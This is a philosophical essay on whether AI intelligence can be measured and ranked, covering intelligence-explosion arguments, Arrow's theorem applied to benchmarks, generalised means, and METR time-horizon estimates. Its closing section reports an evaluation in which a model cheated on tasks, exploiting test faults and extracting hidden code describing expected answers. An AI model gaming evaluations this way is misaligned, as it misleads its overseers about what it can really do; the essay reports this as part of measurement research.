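All three premises are empirical once we have chosen G and H. In 2010 the second premise seemed speculative. Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI, and that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. By 2026 academics were arguing in *Nature* about whether it had already arrived, and companies were competing over coding benchmarks. Either way, programming is now a much more plausible choice for G. But the argument requires a system that is better than people at designing AI systems, and a model that does well on coding tests may not be.

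How plausible the third premise is depends heavily on what H is. Chalmers mentions doing science, creating weapons, bringing about world peace and being happy, and he finds the premise more plausible for science than for happiness. He also warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. But the premise only has to hold for one type of system that we could go on building. G also doesn't have to improve H directly, as long as it improves the ability to make systems with H. For example, someone who can't write poetry might still write a program that can.

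Chalmers calls the first premise the most crucial, and it could fail because of diminishing returns. Suppose a 10% improvement in one generation allows only a 5% improvement in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but they would total only about 21%.

The phrase "nothing gets in the way" covers disasters, limited resources, laws against building such systems, and a lack of interest in building them. Chalmers thinks lack of motivation and active prevention are the most likely obstacles. He limits the phrase to what prevents systems from using capacities they have, because if it covered everything that might stop an intelligence explosion, the conclusion would be true whatever happened.

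All three premises also assume that we can compare systems on G and on H. This is easier than comparing them on intelligence, but the same kind of disagreement can arise on a smaller scale. For example, if one program writes code faster and another writes safer code, two customers could disagree about which is the better programmer.

### Where a scale comes back

Chalmers removes the word "intelligence" from the argument but keeps "proportionate". In his formal version, every system has a positive value of G. If one system has twice as much G as another, the best system it can create must have at least twice as much G as the best the other can create. If we can build a system 10% better than ourselves, each generation can then be at least 10% better than the last, and the forty-ninth will have more than 100 times our G. But "10% better" and "100 times" are meaningful only if G is measured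 on a ratio scale.

Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. Suppose we and three generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, so each generation is twice as good as the one before. If we relabel these scores as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the order is the same, but the last generation is only a third better than the one that made it. Chalmers responds by using only measures that fit our intuitions about how large the differences are, so his argument depends on those intuitions being good.

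We could try to state the argument using order alone: each system can build a better programmer than itself, which can do the same in turn. This needs no scale, but it doesn't show that the systems will reach superintelligence, because the improvements might shrink. A walker who covers half of the remaining distance each day keeps getting closer but never arrives. We would have to add that after some number of generations the machines beat every person at science, or whatever else we care about. That premise needs no scale either, but it assumes much of what the proportionate gains were supposed to prove.

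Yudkowsky focuses on growth, and asks whether improvements in AI would feed further improvements strongly enough to keep going. He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In Fermi's pile the average reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing from the analogy. One important difference is that nobody has a unit of intelligence to count, whereas physicists can count neutrons. Yudkowsky suggests that it may be wiser to study growth in things we can observe more directly.

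Alexander makes the weaker claim that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, and anyone who does can become stronger. He thinks people have already done something similar with their minds, for example by inventing writing. His example works without units of strength or intelligence. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that he had argued for an increase in intelligence but not an explosion. Another replied that the growth would be exponential if AI systems improve at a rate proportional to the intelligence applied to them, but this again requires a scale for measuring intelligence.

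Critics of an intelligence explosion often argue about growth as well. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this version can't be stated without a scale for intelligence. Thorstad thinks it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect machines to overtake us at nearly everything, but more slowly and without an explosion.

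### Kelly's trade-offs and Chollet's bottlenecks

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly denied that intelligence has a single dimension. He also argued that a mind can't be good at everything, because "you cannot optimize every dimension". He compared a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to Kelly, accepts the maxim that nothing can be best at everything. But a superintelligence, as Good and Bostrom define it, has to beat people, not every specialised program. A Swiss army knife may be worse than a proper saw and still be much better than bare hands. Since 2017, general language models have also taken over many language tasks that used to require specialised systems, which counts against the maxim.

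Kelly also asked why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum of intelligence. The blog reply lists ways in which biology holds us back: bigger brains need more energy and have to fit through the birth canal, neurons can't shrink much further without misfiring, and evolution selected us for having children rather than for solving technical problems. Chalmers likewise thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit. These are good reasons to think that something more intelligent than us is possible, but weaker reasons to think that we can build it, which is a separate premise in Chalmers's argument.

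Chollet published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* the same year, two years before he proposed his own measure. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so improving a brain by itself would not make it arbitrarily more intelligent. In his view, most of what makes people capable lies outside their heads, in things like language, books and tools. One reply is that machines may use those things too, since a model can learn from our books and work with our software without having to recreate them.

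Chollet's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that systems that improve themselves run into bottlenecks. Far more people do physics than in the past, but he thought it had advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. If AI research is similar, proportionate gains may never come. This is an objection to explosive growth, not to the idea that machines could surpass us. Chollet also needs a scale to compare progress in the two half-centuries, as much as the people he criticises need one.

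### The objection to quantities

The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, by Notes from the Circus, criticizes the whole debate for assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. It objects to a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". It also objects to a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, then extrapolated the trend to AGI by 2027.

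The essay uses the psychologist Joel Michell's test for whether an attribute is a quantity. Its larger amounts must be made up of smaller ones, as a two-metre length is made up of two one-metre lengths. Scientists have to show that an attribute has this structure before they can measure it, and Michell thinks psychologists skipped that step. The essay gives the Mohs scale of mineral hardness as a warning. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

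The best reply is that people who hold the rough view can accept nearly all of this. Diamond is still harder than topaz, and mineralogists knew this before they could say by how much. Notes from the Circus accepts that scores on different mental tests tend to agree, and says that anyone who denies that intelligence can be ranked has to explain why. The essay does weaken Altman's formula and Aschenbrenner's line, at least as statements about intelligence itself. It does not affect Good's definition, because a machine could surpass every person at every intellectual task even if intelligence were not a quantity.

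Many worries about speed can also be stated without amounts of intelligence, by using dates and tasks. "AI will be a hundred times as intelligent as we are by 2035" requires a ratio scale, while "By 2035, AI will design better drugs than any team of chemists" requires only a way to compare drugs. The blog reply to Kelly concedes that there is little evidence for exponential growth, but adds that steady or irregular growth could still be too fast for people to keep up with. We could check whether that was happening by comparing the time a new system takes to appear with the time people take to understand the last one.

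## Whether conflicting weightings can be combined into one ranking

Rough comparisons can settle large gaps, but people often have to choose between systems that are close together. People often settle disagreements by voting, and we could rank AI systems the same way, with people, abilities or tests as the voters. However, social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one, includes a proof that every voting rule of a certain kind has a serious fault.

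### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose three new systems, L, M and N, take the tests in proofs, customer support and coding, and each test counts as one vote.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | L | M | N |
| Customer support | M | N | L |
| Coding | N | L | M |

L beats M on proofs and coding, so it wins by two votes to one. M beats N by the same margin, on proofs and customer support, and N beats L by the same margin, on customer support and coding. The majority's ranking is therefore a cycle, although each test's ranking is consistent. Three people with these rankings would have the same problem, known as Condorcet's paradox.

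Someone who compares the systems two at a time and drops the loser can therefore make any of them win by choosing which pair to compare first. Starting with L and M makes N the final winner, because L beats M and then loses to N. Starting with M and N makes L the final winner, because M beats N and then loses to L.

### Arrow's theorem

We might hope to find a better voting rule, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate his theorem for words like "healthy", which depend on several things at once. If tests are the voters and AI systems are the candidates, the conditions are:

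- The rule uses only the order in which each test ranks the systems. It ignores how large a lead is, and can't compare a lead on one test with a lead on another.
- The result is a total order, with no cycles or unranked pairs.
- The rule works for any combination of test results, including a system that comes first in mathematics and last in conversation.
- If one system beats another on every test, it ranks higher overall.
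- The order of two systems depends only on how the tests rank those two, so the launch of a third system can't change it.
- No test is a dictator, meaning a test that decides the overall order whenever it puts one system above another, whatever the other tests show.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all six conditions when at least three systems are ranked on a finite number of tests. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Average scores break the first condition because they depend on the size of each lead.

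Rules that award points for position can reverse the order of two systems when a third is added. Suppose a leaderboard gives a system one point for each rival it beats on each of five benchmarks. System J beats K on three of them, so J leads by 3 to 2. Then a company launches W, which loses to K on all five benchmarks and to J on the three where J beat K, but beats J on the other two. K now leads J by 7 to 6, although neither system has changed.

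Real benchmarks have had similar problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, also treated tasks as voters and models as candidates. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't matter. The benchmarks are now old, but the finding suggests that adding varied tasks to represent more views of intelligence may make a ranking less stable.

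The cycle of L, M and N also helps explain why the theorem is true. Suppose that whenever all the tests in a group put one system above another, the overall ranking does too. All the tests together form such a group. We can split the group into two parts, with one ranking the systems L, M, N and the other M, N, L, while any tests outside the group rank them N, L, M.

Both parts put M above N, so M must rank above N overall. If M also ranks above L, the overall ranking follows the second part alone, because every other test puts L above M. If M doesn't rank above L, then L must rank above N, and the overall ranking follows the first part alone, because every other test puts N above L. A little more work shows that the overall ranking must then follow that same part on every pair of systems. We can split that part in the same way, and repeat until a single test remains, which is a dictator.

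### What the theorem means for the word "intelligent"

D'Ambrosio and Hedden think we rely on a rule for combining different aspects of health when we call one person healthier than another. Depending on the context, there may be no acceptable rule, exactly one, or several. If there is none, "healthier overall" is incoherent, and we can only say that someone is healthier in some respect. If there is one, the comparison is exact, and if there are several, it is vague.

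They deny that most such words are incoherent, because people use them successfully. This is a fairly good reason, but the success may come mostly from easy cases. People could sensibly compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 even if their concept of intelligence didn't settle which of two closely matched models is more intelligent.

They also doubt that there is usually one correct rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule that meets certain conditions if we allow cycles. A similar proof exists for ranking by dominance if we allow unranked pairs. Both proofs assume that every voter counts equally. This assumption makes more sense when the voters are people than when they are abilities, because fairness is a reason to give people equal votes and we don't owe fairness to a coding test.

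That leaves vagueness, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden find most plausible. On this view, a claim is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable rule. If the mathematician's and the manager's weightings are both acceptable, system A is definitely more intelligent than C, but it is indeterminate whether A is more intelligent than B.

On their preferred view, either A is at least as intelligent as B or B is at least as intelligent as A, even if nothing settles which. They compare this to ranking the health of Bill, who has strong muscles and a mediocre heart, against a long series of versions of Suzy. Every version has slightly weaker muscles than Bill, but each has a slightly healthier heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no clear point at which Suzy overtakes him.

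The linguist Galit Sassoon has suggested that "intelligent" is a matter of counting the respects in which someone reaches the required standard, and that a person with at least as many as another is at least as intelligent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this rule would rank two people as equally intelligent if they reached the same standards, even if one was better in every respect. AI tests with pass marks have the same flaw if they report only the number of passes.

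We might also try to escape Arrow's theorem by ignoring combinations of abilities that rarely occur. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that someone with extremely high verbal intelligence is unlikely to have extremely poor spatial reasoning, so we might not mind a rule that couldn't handle such a person. This argument is less convincing for AI systems, which often have mixes of abilities that would be very odd in a person. Economists have also proved similar impossibility results that don't require a rule to handle every combination.

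### Measurements on different scales

The voters may also provide different kinds of information. Suppose the manager has each chatbot's reply time in seconds (a ratio scale), an ability score (an interval scale), and the customers' ranking of the chatbots (only an ordinal scale).

*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. The theorem assumes conditions much like Arrow's, and also that tiny changes in the scores don't reverse the ranking and that amounts on one type of scale can't be compared with amounts on another. Under these conditions, one group of measurements must decide the whole ranking, and the rest can't even break ties. In the manager's case, the ranking might depend only on reply times.

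She could reduce all three measurements to rankings, but she would lose information and still face Arrow's theorem. She could also turn the customers' order into numbers by giving each chatbot a point for every rival it beats, but the points would be arbitrary, and a weak rival like W could change the result. If she allowed sudden reversals, she could rank by reply time and use the other measurements to break ties, but a chatbot that was a thousandth of a second faster would then beat a far more able one.

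Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too narrow an idea of measurement. If every reply time changes from 2 to 4, the chatbots may have become slower, or someone may have changed the unit from seconds to half-seconds. The theorem requires a rule to treat these cases alike because the numbers are the same in both. Hedden and Nebel propose a qualitative framework for comparisons across different dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain that Nebel's approach works with quantities such as 70 kilograms instead of bare numbers such as 70. A rule can then depend on the actual delay, whatever the unit.

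This allows many more rules, but Hedden and Nebel deliberately don't recommend one. The manager would still have to decide how much a second of delay matters compared with a more helpful answer.

### When every environment has a vote

The proof of Arrow's theorem splits a group of voters until only one is left, who is the dictator. With infinitely many voters, the splitting may never end, so there needn't be a dictator. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander applies this idea to Legg and Hutter's agents. He treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same.

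A mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which sets of environments are large enough to win the election. For every set, either it wins or the set of all the other environments does, but not both. Adding environments to a winning set can't make it lose. The environments that any two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

The last requirement prevents cycles. If L beats M in one winning set of environments, and M beats N in another, then L beats N in every environment the two sets share. That overlap is also a winning set, so L ranks above N. Majority rule doesn't meet this requirement. In the earlier example, L beat M on proofs and coding, and M beat N on proofs and customer support, but the two majorities shared only proofs, which isn't a majority.

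Samuel Alexander proves that the result is a total order of all the agents he considers, none of which act at random. He also proves that replacing both members of a simple kind of team with more intelligent agents makes the team more intelligent. Such a team acts like its first member if the first observation is an even number, and like its second member if it is odd. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same voting method because its authors couldn't prove the results they wanted for Legg and Hutter's measure.

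To avoid a dictator, the method needs a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can specify an example. Samuel Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates people who think intelligence can't be defined. Different ultrafilters can also produce different rankings of the same agents, so someone who wants a single ranking has to choose between ultrafilters that nobody can specify.

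The size of a win doesn't matter either. An agent gets the same vote for earning 10,000 more reward than its rival as for earning 0.00001 more. Samuel Alexander defends this by arguing that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by any positive number leaves the environment essentially the same.

He also proves that, under this method, a team whose members take over in different environments is always exactly as intelligent as one of its members. If one agent is excellent at mathematics and very bad at languages, and another is the opposite, a team that always gives the task to the right agent seems more intelligent than either. The method still ranks the team equal to one of them, which is strange if intelligence involves doing many things well.

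Even with infinitely many voters, some choices remain open. One agent might stop as soon as it has earned a total reward of 1, while another carries on. If environments can punish agents, the second may lose the reward that the first keeps, but it may also earn far more. Samuel Alexander thinks that whether the first or the second is more intelligent should depend on how much we dislike risk.

The method can't rank real systems on real benchmarks, because there are only finitely many benchmarks. With a finite list of tests, every ultrafilter makes one test the dictator, meaning that test alone determines the ranking.

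### Different ways to average the same scores

Benchmarks usually provide scores, not just rankings. If a 10-point lead means the same on every test, a weighted sum meets all of Arrow's conditions except the restriction to rankings. But other ways of combining scores can produce different rankings, even with the same tests and weights.

Suppose one system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three tests, and another scores 65 on each.

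| Way of combining the scores | 100, 100, 10 | 65, 65, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 46 | 65 |
| Harmonic mean | 25 | 65 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 65 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, the geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The uneven system ranks first only on the arithmetic mean, because the other two give more weight to its weakest score.

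We can sometimes choose the method from facts about the job. If the scores are success rates and the three kinds of task arrive separately and equally often, the uneven system will complete 70% of them and the even one 65%. If every job instead requires all three tasks in a row, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the uneven system will complete 10% of the jobs and the even one about 27%. In that case, multiplying gives the right ranking.

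Multiplying also avoids some problems with units. Suppose J can complete tasks that take a person 4 hours and can read 10 pages a second, while K can complete 2-hour tasks and read 15 pages a second. If we add the numbers, K leads by 17 to 14, but if we convert the hours to minutes first, J leads by 250 to 135. If we multiply, J leads by the same ratio in either unit. D'Ambrosio and Hedden cite a proof that, for scores with a true zero and unrelated units, multiplying is essentially the only method that meets some standard conditions. But we can give one score more influence by raising it to a higher power, and the proof doesn't determine which powers to use.

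Fares Fourati applies different means to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored. His paper, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average lets a system make up for having no long-term memory by being excellent at mathematics. His formula for a generalised mean of *n* scores is:

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

The number *p* determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value.

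| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is one point higher than the sum of the ten GPT-5 scores given earlier. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so it never ranks below GPT-4. But it looks much further from an educated adult when Fourati averages over the range.

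Some of these numbers depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero too, so he replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. Using 10⁻³ instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 32%, and using 10⁻⁹ would lower it to about 8%.

With this method, a small improvement in a weak ability can also raise the overall score sharply. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories but is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55%.

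Fourati mainly argues that abilities depend on each other, and that a serious weakness in one limits what the whole system can do. Psychologists have found that poor working memory can limit people's reasoning, but a machine's abilities may not depend on each other in the same way. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics despite scoring zero for storing memories. That zero would matter far more in a job that required remembering last week's work.

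He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence for his measure, because there are only two comparisons, each model is compared on a different benchmark, and a puzzle score need not equal a percentage of human ability.

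Fourati repeated the exercise with 17 benchmarks and four newer models. Gemini 3 Pro came first for every value of *p* he tried, but the order of two other models depends on the choice of mean. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3), mainly because it scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, compared with 36.2% for Claude. Fourati accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

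### Ways out, and what they leave undecided

One way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to make the scores comparable. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that comparisons across different dimensions can seem nonsensical, and it may be just as odd to ask whether a lead in proofs is larger than a lead in customer support. But the manager can often make such comparisons for her own purposes. If a solved call saves her company £5 and a coding mistake costs it £50, she can compare the two in money. The mathematician might not care about either amount. Comparable scores make a total order possible, but people with different purposes will often convert the scores differently.

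Majority voting is also less likely to produce a cycle when the voters have similar rankings. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen showed that an odd number of voters with no ties in their rankings can't produce a majority cycle if every set of three systems includes one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. In the earlier cycle, L, M and N each came first, second and third in different voters' rankings. If no voter had ranked M last, there could not have been a cycle.

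*Beyond Arrow* (2026), on benchmarks with several criteria, cites Sen's paper and later research on sets of rankings that avoid cycles. This approach is promising for language models, since different benchmarks often rank them similarly. But someone still has to choose which tests to include, and the rankings may no longer be similar if we add people or very specialised systems.

A more cautious option is to keep only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. Hedden and Nebel mention that Sen applied this idea to economic inequality. One country counts as more unequal than another if several reasonable measures of inequality all rank it that way, and pairs that the measures rank differently are left unranked. For AI systems, this would mean ranking one above another only if every seriously proposed weighting does, which gives a partial order.

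How many pairs of models we can rank depends on which weightings we allow. Among Fourati's four models, Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 17 benchmarks, but that is the only one of the six pairs in which one model dominates the other. Gemini 3 Pro also beats GPT-5.1 on 16 of the 17, but loses on a coding benchmark by 76.2% to 76.3%. If we allow every possible weighting, we can't rank those two models because of that tenth of a point. But if the other 16 benchmarks share their weight equally, GPT-5.1 ranks higher only when the coding benchmark has more than 99% of the total weight. Hardly anyone would propose such a weighting, so it seems reasonable to exclude it. To rank closer pairs, people would have to agree on which other weightings to exclude.

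Hedden and Nebel also consider choosing only a winner, without ranking the rest. Many buyers would be happy with that, but it leaves open which of two losing systems is more intelligent, and similar impossibility results apply to rules for choosing winners.

A partial order can still help someone choose. If one company employed the mathematician and the manager and could buy only one of their three original systems, it could rule out C and choose between A and B on price.

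## Whether distances on an intelligence scale mean anything

A company choosing between two AI systems needs to know which is better, but may not need to know by how much. Someone who asks whether AI is improving faster than it used to has to compare the sizes of improvements.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on some scale, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which makes the second gain larger than the first. Taking square roots gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, which makes the second gain smaller. All three sets of numbers rank the models in the same order, so they are equally good on an ordinal scale, and the claim that progress is accelerating is neither true nor false on such a scale. That claim requires an interval scale, and "twice as intelligent" requires a ratio scale.

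Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that we have no intelligence scale for AI on which distances mean anything. In one popular graph, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise in nearly a straight line. In another, from the nonprofit METR, the length of task that models can complete rises ever more steeply. Lewis thinks the two graphs show much the same progress on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

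### From scores to abilities

Getting from a test result to a claim about ability takes two steps, one from the score to whatever the test measures and another from there to what we care about. Lewis points out that a ranking can hold even if both steps are rough. If you get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I get 4, you are probably better at maths than I am, but it would be absurd to conclude that you are 50% better.

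The sizes of differences carry over only if both steps are nearly exact, as they sometimes are in sport. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But a footballer who runs 10% faster than another isn't 10% better at football.

Raw benchmark scores are like the maths test. A score of 20% is twice a score of 10%, but it doesn't necessarily show twice the ability, because a model that scores zero may still have some ability and one with full marks may have more to learn. The same gain in score can also matter more at some points on the scale than at others. An autopilot that gets 99% of its control inputs right may be useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would be extraordinary.

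Elo ratings, which chess players use, have a clearer meaning. A player rated 100 points higher should take about 64% of the points in a match, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. A related scale, Bradley-Terry strength, has a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. We can apply it to a benchmark by treating each question as a game. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 to 1, and one that gets a third right has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong.

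These are real ratios, but they are ratios of the odds of winning. In chess, those odds are close to what we mean by ability, though Lewis has doubts even there. The best chess programs never lose to people, and we might hesitate to call them infinitely better. In other fields, the odds of winning are further from what we mean by ability. A model that beats another on a coding benchmark 999 times out of 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

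### The curve behind the capability index

The ECI uses an S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into capability, and the shape of that curve determines the distances between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as a gain of one unit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. If Epoch AI had assumed a straight line, the first gain would be about three times as large as the second.

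We can't tell from the scores which curve is right. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends, which accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. Better data might help, as it did in chess. Elo ratings originally used a different curve, but it predicted too few upsets, so the people who ran them switched. AI benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to settle the question in the same way.

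Lewis accepts that the choice of curve mostly affects small gaps between similar models. Even ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the ECI scores. But ranks are a poor measure of the pace of progress, because if a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, its best model would climb a hundred places instead of one.

A more important assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and can only be shifted or stretched. If each curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

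Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 on the index might be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people found the later advance less impressive. They suggested that the data on early models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change seem smaller. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the distances come from the assumptions and were never likely to match anyone's impressions.

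### Michell's challenge to psychology

Psychologists face the same problem with people. Joel Michell complains that they assume a trait is a quantity when they choose a statistical model, then treat the model's output as a measurement of that trait. In traditional IQ testing, for example, testers rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers made it so. The scores therefore can't show that intelligence follows a bell curve.

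Item response theory, on which the ECI is based, seems to do better because it uses the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its strictest version, the Rasch model, requires every question to have the same slope. A given lead in ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, much as a lead in Elo does in every game. But testers have to throw out the questions that don't fit, and the resulting scale still measures the ability to answer questions. Lewis calls this "the right ruler for the wrong thing". The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so a given lead doesn't even multiply the odds by the same factor on every benchmark.

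Michell also raises a puzzle about perfect tests. Suppose everyone above a certain level of ability always gets a question right, and everyone below it always gets it wrong. With a set of such questions, we could tell that someone who passes the ten easiest is ahead of someone who passes only nine, but not how far ahead. We get distances only when people are inconsistent, succeeding on some questions of a given difficulty and failing on others, and it would be strange if we could measure intelligence only because our questions were imperfect.

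One reply is that the inconsistency is informative. Someone who solves 90% of similar problems differs from someone who solves 60%, and a perfect question would not show this difference. But the reply holds only if the inconsistency comes from how ability works rather than from something like careless wording.

None of this proves that intelligence isn't a quantity. Early thermometers also disagreed, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly unevenly, and scientists spent a long time improving both their instruments and their theories to get a better temperature scale. Lewis thinks the same could happen for AI but doubts it will happen soon. Early thermometer makers could check their work against the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI testers have few fixed points like these.

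### Minutes or doublings

METR's measure has the advantage of a familiar unit, time. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing people. They then fit an S-shaped curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less time than a person needs. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

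Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is twice as long as another's. It is less clear that the model is twice as capable. The table shows the gains from GPT-4 to two versions of Claude. The GPT-4 figure comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | | |
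| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 289 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

If each extra minute is an equal gain in capability, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If each doubling is an equal gain, the update was about a fifth as large as the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the first reading is plainly wrong. On that reading, a similar result follows for anything that keeps doubling, because the latest doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

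Lewis suggests that time horizons grow so quickly because the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child may need a minute for a multiplication that an adult remembers at once, and an adult may need weeks with a textbook to answer a question that a mathematics doctoral student could answer far more quickly. We wouldn't normally say that the student is thousands of times better at maths. On this account, steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in time horizons.

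The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. If everyone whose times set the task lengths had been ten times as fast, every horizon would be a tenth as long, but the number of doublings between models would be the same. This is a good reason to count doublings, though it doesn't show that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Lewis also found that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points it gains on METR's tasks. Counting doublings may therefore amount to counting percentage points, which has all the problems of raw scores.

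Both readings depend on the horizons being accurate, and the one for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that excluding publicly available tasks lowers the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. If the same exclusion hardly changed the figure for Opus 4.5, the update would amount to only about half a doubling. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), researchers had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

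Because of the assumed curve, a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model does better. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, a few odd failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve stayed high up to longer task lengths and then dropped more steeply, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

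### Three results for one model

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
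|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these results a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model.

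Switching to doublings doesn't make the comparison reliable, because the lowest and highest results are more than 4.5 doublings apart. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, and at that pace the difference equals more than 16 months of progress. METR instead judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That judgement concerned only its rank and rough gaps, so it didn't need an exact horizon.

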